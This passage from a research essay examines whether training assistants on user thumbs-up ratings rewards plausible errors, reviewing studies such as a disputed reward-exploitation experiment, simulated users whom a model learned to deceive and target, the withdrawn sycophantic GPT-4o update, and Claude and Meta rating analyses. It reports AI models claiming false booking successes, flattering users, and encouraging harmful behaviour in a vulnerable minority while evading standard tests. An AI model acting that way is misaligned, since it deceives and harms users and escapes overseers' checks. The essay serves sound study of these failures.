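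The code had cut the texts short, and Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument but not the text, so it couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. When the text lacked the answer, the model couldn't find it and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could only make the model's arguments more persuasive.

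Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and gave the full text to both the question-answering model and the reward model. They also had the model reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

To find out which change mattered, the critics left the text out again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which had been the sign that the original model was exploiting its reward. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn, but the older model or its instructions must have contributed to the exploitation. This conflicts with the critics' summary, which attributes the exploitation entirely to the missing text.

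In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often the repaired model would mislead people when it is wrong. They found that the code for the programming experiment had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't fix this and retrain the model. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on user feedback has had this effect in deployed products.

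Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators with little time can't check a long text either. This is a reasonable defense of hiding the text from the reward model, although the human evaluators in the same study had the text for three minutes. It doesn't justify hiding most of the text from the question-answering model, because an expert would normally have read the source even when the person being advised can't check the advice. The published paper also presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention that the text was missing.

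### What the assistant knows and what the rater can check

The dispute is useful for the latency argument because the repaired experiment resembles a task whose answers can be checked, while the original resembles one whose answers can't. With the full text available, the reward model could score correct answers higher, and training on those scores made the assistant much more accurate. Without the text, training barely improved accuracy. But the critics gave or withheld the text for both models at once, so their comparison doesn't show whether training failed because the assistant lacked the text or because the reward model did.

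The shop experiment helps to separate the two, because its chatbot had the facts and only the raters lacked them.

| | Reward depends on the facts | Reward doesn't depend on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant has the facts | Full texts: accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Shop with hindsight ratings: utility 0.18 | Shop with immediate ratings: utility −0.71 |
| Assistant lacks the facts | Not tested | Shortened texts: accuracy stayed near 50% |

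Blind reward made the assistant less truthful in the shop, where it had the facts, but it couldn't make an assistant without the facts much less accurate, because that assistant was only guessing. User ratings in slow-verifiable domains often belong in the top right cell, because a current assistant may know a good deal of tax law when the person rating it knows none. The comparison is rough, since the experiments used different tasks, models and measures. A cleaner test would be to rerun the reading experiment, giving the assistant the full text and the reward model none of it.

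The programming results are a reason not to treat a whole domain as safe just because checks exist. Evaluators could run every program, but a few simple tests didn't reveal the errors, and the model had trained on a reward with the same weakness.

### Learning which users to mislead

The raters in the experiments so far have been roughly alike. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when raters differ. They trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using a form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, the method that learns from single labels. After each round of conversations and ratings, they trained the model and used the updated version in the next round.

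One of their four settings has a hidden outcome much like the shop's. A user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to react badly to hearing about an error, and the trained model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real traveler might learn at the airport that there was no booking, long after clicking thumbs-up. In the other settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, talked about personal problems as they might with a therapist, or asked political questions. The model learned to play down risks, encourage harmful wishes and agree with extreme opinions in these settings.

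In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only a small minority of users give positive ratings when the assistant encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to the other 98%. Many of the descriptions suggested that the user was gullible, but the result also held without such hints.

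A check rate that is safe on average may not be safe for every group of users. In the worked example, suppose nine raters in ten check every answer and the tenth never does. The average check rate is 0.9, and the right answer leads by 79 points. But if something in the prompt reveals which users never check, the assistant can learn to treat them differently. Among those users the check rate is 0, and the confident wrong answer leads by 20 points.

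The subject of a question is an even more obvious cue than a user's personality. A model that can pick out 2% of users from a short description can certainly tell a question about a lease from one about Python. It could therefore learn to be accurate about code and merely convincing about leases, as the fourth premise predicts. This would tend to keep bad habits within certain domains, whereas Liang and colleagues found them spreading on general benchmarks. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the training mixes domains, which neither experiment tested.

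Common safeguards didn't reliably help. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety training data, up to three quarters of the total, with little effect on the harmful behavior. They also had another model remove problematic conversations before training. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the assistant from claiming false successes, but it then learned to talk users out of traveling, for example by bringing up the weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no problem in the trained models. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the test scores were the same as before training.

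These users were all simulated, and the researchers decided in advance what the users would reward. The experiments show that a model can learn to find and exploit a vulnerable minority if there is one, but they don't measure how many real users would give such answers a thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues argue that a small fraction of vulnerable users is enough, and that some real users are bound to rate for short-term comfort. They also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses. User ratings lack this protection because the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt.

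### Evidence from ordinary training pipelines

In most of these experiments, a flawed rating was the only reward, or nearly so. Commercial assistants train on many signals, and researchers have recently looked for similar damage in models trained by more ordinary methods. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy from every stage. It used three benchmarks for each model, which allowed nine comparisons.

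After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

The benchmark closest to accuracy counted how often a model gave up a correct answer in mathematics or medicine after the user objected.

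| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Two of the three models became less likely to give in. OLMo 3's score on a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions rose 2.2 points during preference training and another 11.7 points in the next stage, which used verifiable rewards. Evidently, a model can become more sycophantic without ratings from people who didn't check its answers.

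This is good evidence that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models. It also fits Shapira and colleagues' condition that training increases a habit only if answers with that habit earn more reward. It is weaker evidence about user ratings, because none of the nine comparisons isolates a reward based on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from the people who asked the questions. Supervised fine-tuning may also depend on human preferences. If its example answers come from older assistants already trained on people's ratings, the new model can learn their habits by imitation before it trains on any ratings itself.

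## What ratings from deployed assistants show

Companies that run chatbots have trained on real users' ratings at a larger scale than any laboratory experiment, and a few have published the results. Their products lack the controls of an experiment, and each company chooses what to disclose. But the ratings come from people who asked their own questions and were affected by the answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

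In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated it every few months by combining many small changes that it had tested separately. The April update changed how the model used fresher data, memory of a user's earlier conversations, and user feedback. To use the feedback, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

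The *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) uses interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct what followed. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

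OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. A model just trained on a reward for thumbs ratings should do well on that measure, so the test was a poor check on whether the new reward was misleading. Daily return visits are a somewhat later and more independent signal, but they also favored HH.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each candidate before release, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The company had no pre-release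 test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. It decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users complained right away about absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

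Users liked the model in tests but hated it within hours of its release. The test results averaged over everyone who took part, whereas the complaints came from the most vocal of some 500 million weekly users. The person who asked about the café also already knew the right answer. Someone who sincerely planned to open a bad café might have given the same reply a thumbs-up and learned that it was wrong only after spending their savings.

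### How much the thumbs contributed

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, not just the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination, though each had looked beneficial alone. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI said this feedback had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

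Changes that look harmless individually can do damage together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.3 points higher. The honest answer wins overall if the thumbs reward has less than 40% of the total weight. If another change, perhaps to the training data, cuts the honest answer's lead on the primary reward to 0.05, the flattering answer wins once the thumbs weight passes about 14%. A developer who tested a 20% thumbs weight without the other change would have seen no problem.

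Other accounts attribute the problem more firmly to user feedback. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company traced the problem to putting too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the same update without the thumbs reward, but it did not report doing so.

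Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version, which the company had just restored. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March. Earlier versions may have learned from ratings in some other way, since OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Or the flattery may have had another source, as it did in the open models that Yang and colleagues examined.

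The episode is good evidence that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can get past a company's checks, and reasonable evidence that this reward helped make an assistant more sycophantic. It provides little evidence about accuracy, because OpenAI published no figures on how often the withdrawn model was wrong, either overall or by subject.

### Which Claude conversations users approve of

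Anthropic has published more about which conversations users rate highly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Claude that could leave a user with false beliefs, with moral judgments that weren't the user's own, or with actions that went against the user's values. They call this disempowerment potential. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the disempowerment potential of the rest from "none" to "severe". On a validation set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

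The researchers first applied this method to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe risk to a user's beliefs, the most common of the three severe risks, appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. In the conversations that put beliefs at risk, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. For example, it confirmed that relatives and colleagues were conspiring against the user.

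The findings about approval come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group of conversations with the share in the whole sample.

| Type of conversation | Typical signs | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk to beliefs, values or actions | Claude confirms a suspicion, judges a partner's character or scripts a message | Above average |
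| User seems to have adopted a false belief | "You've opened my eyes", or acting on the belief | Above average |
| User seems to have judged or acted against their own values | Often regret, such as "it wasn't me" | Well below average |

This resembles a before-and-after comparison. Most users in the top row had given no sign of how things turned out. Those in the middle row had accepted something false, so nothing had gone wrong as far as they knew. Many in the bottom row had followed Claude's advice and seen it go badly. For instance, some had sent a former partner a message that Claude had drafted and then been rejected or blocked. Approval was much lower in the bottom row, just as ratings fell in Liang and colleagues' experiment once shoppers learned what they had bought.

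But the shoppers rated the same service twice, whereas these ratings come from different people in different conversations. The comparison is also partly circular. The classifier put users in the bottom row largely because they had expressed regret, and people who tell Claude they regret taking its advice are likely to give it a thumbs-down. A user who sent a drafted message and got a delighted reply probably wouldn't have been counted as acting against their values. The middle row is biased the other way, because thanking Claude for its help counted as a sign that someone had adopted a false belief. To avoid both problems, a classifier could look only for evidence that users had acted on the advice, such as "I sent it", and ignore how they felt about it.

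The top row is less circular because its categories depend mainly on what Claude said and how much the user deferred to it, so it is the better evidence that users reward these answers before they know the consequences. But a conversation in which the user accepts everything is more likely to end up in this group than one in which the user argues back, and users who argue back are probably harder to please.

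Few users came back to report regret. Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%). The analysis of moderate or severe risk to actions covered 13,172 conversations, roughly 50 times as many. If the rated sample has similar proportions, a thumbs-down from every user who showed these signs would lower approval of the at-risk conversations by only about two percentage points. Other users may have regretted taking the advice without returning to the conversation. Late ratings are therefore probably too rare to correct the early ones.

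Ratings may also shift away from subjects that users can check quickly. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why, but one explanation they offer is that people had fewer basic failures to complain about as the models improved. Users whose code runs have little reason to click thumbs-down, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback.

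### The same prompt, with different answers

High approval for a type of conversation doesn't show that users would have rated a more careful answer lower. People who want support for a breakup may be generous raters. The pattern held in every domain the researchers checked, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain it, but requests also differ within a domain. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. That comparison matters because algorithms such as GRPO learn only from differences between answers to the same prompt.

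Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a test that kept the prompt the same. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations ending in a request that could lead to a bad answer, such as a user asking Claude to confirm a suspicion or make a decision for them. They kept the 360 most likely to lead to one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and another Claude model flagged those that encouraged the user to give up their own judgment. The researchers then used a preference model, which is a reward model Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose the best answer from larger and larger sets.

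The share of disempowering answers among the winners changed very little as the sets grew. It would have risen if the standard preference model had favored these answers, or fallen if the model had penalized them. The model therefore neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged them, although it did prefer them in individual cases.

One of those cases shows how hard the answers are to classify. A user with a report due at five o'clock had not eaten by one in the afternoon and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". Both answers recommended eating something and then going back to the report. The first gave firm orders, while the second ended by asking the user what sounded doable. Only the first counted as disempowering. The preference model scored the first 0.838 and the second −0.139, which means about a 73% chance of preferring the first if the scores work as in the Bradley-Terry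 formula. Many people would also prefer the first answer, because the advice was sound and the user had asked for a decision.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was noisy and sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference. This noise would make a real preference in either direction harder to detect. The prompts were also artificial, chosen to provoke bad answers rather than to represent ordinary use.

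The result is still mildly reassuring about training that relies on a carefully built preference model. It doesn't test training on user ratings, because the researchers didn't build a second preference model from them. Running both models on the same 360 prompts would show whether the approval in the table comes from the answers or from the kind of people who ask for them.

### Hearts at Meta

In Meta's experiment with hearts, Han and colleagues changed only the weight on hearts and randomly assigned users to the versions. This design isolates the effect of a user signal, which the GPT-4o episode can't do. At the highest weight, hearts rose 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages, a small absolute increase but far too large to be chance. The 9.7% rise at the lower weight is less certain, with a plausible range of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million.

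Among the ten most common uses, the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. They also became more likely to say goodbye:

| Weight on hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because users often give a heart as they end a conversation. The reward model learned this association, and the assistant then learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. The version trained with the highest weight on this reward model repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish.

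Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline did. Some of those questions were probably filler, such as asking how else the assistant could help. But an assistant that learns to avoid questions could do harm in medicine or law, where good advice often depends on a detail the user left out. The user would get a quick answer that looked complete and might not learn for a long time that the missing question mattered.

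These results, which come from a real product, strongly support the third premise, that training makes an assistant do more of whatever earns high ratings. They are weaker evidence for the second, that users reward plausible errors. When Han and colleagues read messages that had received hearts, they found many that were encouraging or ended a conversation pleasantly, but also factual answers that users apparently took to be correct. The reward model's weakness on facts may mean that hearts carried little information about truth, or that the model, with only eight billion parameters, contained too little factual knowledge to identify true answers.

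The researchers chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people would keep using the assistant. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Hearts are therefore a reasonable proxy for satisfaction that lasts beyond the moment of rating, but not for good advice, since people also came back more often to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw.

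Nie and colleagues on Meta's AI characters team later reported that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. They concluded that training directly on predicted thumbs would reproduce the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT, which was one reason they decided against it.

Another reason was the failure of their twelfth version. A reward model based on user conversations scored it above the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high rate. But a second reward model, based on conversations with the company's own testers, scored it higher in only 43.7%, and users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in a live test. The system's main reward came from annotators' choices rather than thumbs, so the failure shows that optimizing too hard for any learned reward can backfire. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything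 above 65% as a warning.

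## Whether the gap is wider where outcomes come late

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have published evidence that users' approval can diverge from what is good for them, but none of it compares the accuracy of rated answers across subjects. That comparison is needed to support the fourth premise, that the gap between looking right and being right is wider in slow-verifiable domains than in fast ones.

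### What a comparison has to measure

Youden's index for a domain $d$, written $J_d$, is the approval rate of right answers minus that of wrong answers. If the premise holds, $J_d$ should be high where most raters know the outcome and low or negative where few do. To test this, a study needs users' ratings, a verdict on correctness that doesn't come from those users, and an estimate of the check rate for each of at least two domains.

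The domains also have to be compared within a single study, because $J_d$ depends heavily on which wrong answers people see. The two medical experiments found leads of 8 and 53 points, so a difference between a medical study and a programming study could come entirely from the choice of errors.

Searches turned up no study with all of these parts, and none that varied the delay itself across domains. Several studies have some of the parts.

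### Voting after the code has run

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) come closest to changing the check rate within one domain, programming. For *BigCodeArena*, they built a website where users ask for a program and get answers from two unnamed models. The site runs both programs and shows the results side by side, and users can click through the web page or game, or edit the code, before they vote. In one example, both models wrote photo gallery code that looked reasonable as text, but only one version produced a working grid of pictures.

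The researchers then asked AI models to predict the votes. Most did substantially better when they saw the results of running the code as well as the code itself. So the results contained information that influenced users' votes and that the models couldn't easily get from the code alone. This supports the half of the premise about fast domains, that a quick outcome can change the rating.

The study by Zhuo and colleagues doesn't show how much running the code improved the accuracy of users' votes. It used the votes themselves as the benchmark, and a user may prefer one gallery to another because it is prettier. A comparison with people who voted without running any code would help, and the site may have collected some of the data. The researchers dropped conversations in which no code had run, along with very short ones, before analyzing the remaining 4,731 votes. The conversations without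 code runs would be an imperfect comparison group, since people who don't run the code probably differ from people who do. Randomly hiding the results from half of the users would solve that problem.

### Ratings of answers that are hard to check

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined AI models' advice on problems such as a partner secretly tracking someone's phone, where outcomes come late. Experts judged which answers were perfect. Other participants rated how confident they felt about following each answer and how difficult it would be. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between the answers that experts considered perfect and the rest.

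The premise predicts this result for a domain where a victim may not find out for months whether the tracking has stopped. But the participants also agreed poorly with one another, and noisy ratings can hide a real difference. Being confident about following advice also isn't quite the same as judging it to be right. The comparison included no domain where outcomes come quickly, so the result could reflect how laypeople rate AI answers on any subject.

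There is some evidence that the gap is wider where outcomes come late. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) had participants read models' answers and explanations, then estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. It measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

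| Model and question type | AUC of people's estimates | AUC of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.592 | 0.781 |

If estimates for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to an unchecked lead of at most about 13 points. That is close to the 8 points in the GPT-3 medical experiment, although these figures average over all the questions. Low leads may therefore be normal wherever people judge an answer without checking it. In that case, domains would differ mainly in how often people check, as the premise requires. The models are old, but the last column is also relevant to current assistants, because a model that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones better than its raters do could learn which errors they miss.

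Even with expert raters, answers still need to be checked for correctness. On the website *SciArena* (2025), researchers compare AI answers to questions about the scientific literature, for which no automatic check exists. Its developers collected 20,832 votes and tested their quality by checking whether annotators agreed with one another and stayed consistent over time. Three of the developers also reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community. The agreement and consistency tests can detect careless voting, but they can miss an error that all the raters find plausible, because the raters will still agree.

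### Feedback in chat logs

Users also react to answers in their next message, and researchers have used logs of these reactions to study whether feedback helps more on some tasks than others. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) collected conversations where a user complained about an answer. They had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer, either from scratch or using the complaint, and trained small models on the results.

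Training Vicuna-7B, one of these models, on complaints from the Chatbot Arena website raised its score on a set of short questions from 6.53 to 6.68 but lowered its score on a set of longer, harder requests from 28.7 to 24.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder requests may already have been clear, so that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes did worse. However, harder requests don't necessarily have later outcomes, and another AI model assigned all the scores.

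The automatic scoring may have hidden the benefit. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise answers with and without seeing users' complaints. On real conversations, the larger model addressed the complaint in 89% of cases when it could see it and 70% when it couldn't. Yet when only the revision made with feedback had addressed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time. The judge tended to favor stylistic changes over substantive corrections.

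Users do know things that an automatic judge misses, at least when they put them into words, but it is unclear whether that knowledge is as good in slow domains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed answers they knew to be wrong, so they had a model insert errors into good ones. Human checkers confirmed that this had spoiled 92% of a sample of answers to hard prompts, mostly programming, mathematics and logic, but only 59% of a sample of creative writing, so the main results leave creative writing out. This suggests that the premise is hard to test in general, because researchers prefer to measure the accuracy of feedback where they can establish the truth, and users can usually establish it there too.

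A much larger dataset covers seven domains but has the same gap. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million real judgments, such as votes on answers, patent grants and decisions to accept a programmer's changes. They measured how much of each kind of preference a model could predict from criteria that a program can check or that people can put into words. In programming, mathematics, journalism and law, these criteria captured at least 85% of what a model trained on the full text could predict, compared with 61% to 85% in humor, fiction and peer review.

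Law falls in the same group as programming here, although a patent examiner takes far longer to reach a decision than a program takes to run. How well people can state what they want is evidently separate from how soon they learn whether they got it. Even in programming, the stated criteria did not account for up to 28% of the predictable preference on some tasks. These results don't measure whether the preferred texts were correct, so they can't be used to determine where preference and correctness diverge most.

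### The same pattern in every domain

Anthropic's study of rated Claude conversations contains the most direct evidence against the idea that the gap is wider where outcomes come late. Sharma and colleagues found that users approved of risky conversations at above-average rates, with "consistent patterns across all domains", but published only the overall figures. If users approve of risky answers just as much in software as in relationships, being able to check an answer quickly seems to offer little protection against approving a risky one.

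"Consistent" could mean that approval was above average in every domain, even if the excess was several times larger in some than in others. The risk of a false belief also differs from a wrong answer, and the few software conversations with a moderate or severe risk are unlikely to be typical. A user who asks Claude to confirm that colleagues are sabotaging their code is asking about software, but running the code won't settle the question. The check rate in such a conversation may be as low as in one about a marriage.

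Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by publishing approval rates for each domain, labeled by whether the user had tested the answer before rating it. Until then, the result is evidence against a large difference between domains but doesn't rule one out.

### Misjudgments in programming

The contrast between fast and slow domains may be smaller than it seems if people also misjudge AI help in programming. Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, in which evaluators accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, is one sign that they might. Better-known evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers do 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip before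 each task determined whether they could use AI tools.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

These were experts in a fast-verifiable domain, and after months of work they were still wrong about the direction of the effect, though not about whether their code worked. Each programmer did each task only once, so nobody saw how long it would have taken under the other condition. Waiting another year wouldn't have helped, because the rater never observes that outcome. The measured times came from the programmers' own records, but the programmers could draw the right conclusion from these only after the researchers had randomized the tasks and compared the averages.

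A second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, gave a different picture, as METR (2026) reported in February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. The developers' expectations did have some predictive value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

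AI tools have since improved a good deal. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects programmers now, but it is still good evidence that people who can test every answer may misjudge how much AI helps them.

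Security fits the latency argument more closely, because a flaw can go unnoticed for years in code that runs without errors. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), participants with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller effect. Among 58 student programmers writing a shopping list program in the language C, those with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without.

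Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their rates of insecure code are out of date. Perry and colleagues' finding that confidence rose as security fell is more relevant here. The fourth premise implies this pattern for a slow-verifiable quality, and it appeared inside a fast-verifiable domain. But most programmers aren't security specialists, so lack of expertise could explain the pattern without latency.

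Other problems with code surface during review or automated builds, too late to affect the rating of a programmer who clicks thumbs-up when a function first runs. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed 300 million work events at 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, programmers produced more code, but colleagues took longer to review it, left more comments and sent a larger share back for revision. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests software for its customers, showing that the share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, a five-year low.

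These findings weaken the case for dividing subjects into fast and slow more than they weaken the idea that people judge less accurately when outcomes come late. Programmers were good judges of what they could see immediately but poor judges of what they could see only later or never.

### Verifiable rewards as a rival explanation

AI models have advanced very quickly in mathematics and programming, and it is tempting to read this as the result the premise predicts. But user ratings may have had little to do with it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The essay lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

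- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The check closely tracks the solution's quality.
- The check can rank solutions, beyond passing or failing them.

Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly argued in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that verifiability best predicts which tasks AI will master. He says a model has to be able to practice, which means starting over, making many attempts and getting a reward for each.

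Latency matters in this explanation too, but for a different reason. Wei's example of a slow check is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test for its effects on health. A developer could test a thousand diets at the same time, but would still have to wait years before using the results to propose better ones. A model practicing on programming problems can go through the same cycle many times in a day. Models would therefore improve faster at programming even without any user ratings.

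Evidence from 2026 fits this explanation well. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI itself. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

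Progress on legal or personal advice is harder to measure for the same reason that it is harder to train assistants to give such advice. Some of the apparent gap between domains may therefore come from measurement. An assistant could have become much better at advising tenants without scoring higher on any benchmark.

Both explanations could be true, since automatic checks could drive progress in programming while early ratings hold back progress in law. But they make different predictions about the slow domain.

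| Observation | If only verifiable rewards matter | If early ratings also do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong legal answers over successive versions | Become rarer, slowly | Become rarer more slowly, or more common |
| Laypeople's approval of the wrong answers that remain | No increase caused by ratings | Rises as training selects convincing errors |
| Effect of removing user ratings from training | Little change in accuracy | Accuracy improves, more in law than in programming |

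The last row is the most informative, because the pattern in the middle row could also have another cause. A more capable model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain will be harder to spot whatever reward it was trained on. No company is known to have published accuracy by domain for models trained with and without user ratings.

### An experiment that crosses delay with expertise

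Removing the ratings would show whether they do harm, but not whether the harm comes from rating too early or from the raters' lack of training. Researchers could separate these causes by controlling when people learn the outcome, in both a fast domain and a slow one.

A study could use programming problems and closed disputes between landlords and tenants. Each dispute would depend on a question that a tribunal later settled, such as whether a notice to leave was valid. The rulings would have to be too recent to be in the model's training data. For every question, an assistant would write one right and one wrong answer of similar length and tone. Specialists would use the rulings and the results of thorough software tests to confirm which answer was right.

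Half of the raters would be trained in the domain and half would be laypeople. Half of each group would rate an answer right after reading it. The other half would first see the outcome, either the result of running the program or a plain statement of what the tribunal decided. No rater would have to wait a year for an outcome, and the timing would be the same for legal and programming answers. How much higher the right answer is rated than the wrong one would depend on which of the two causes is at work.

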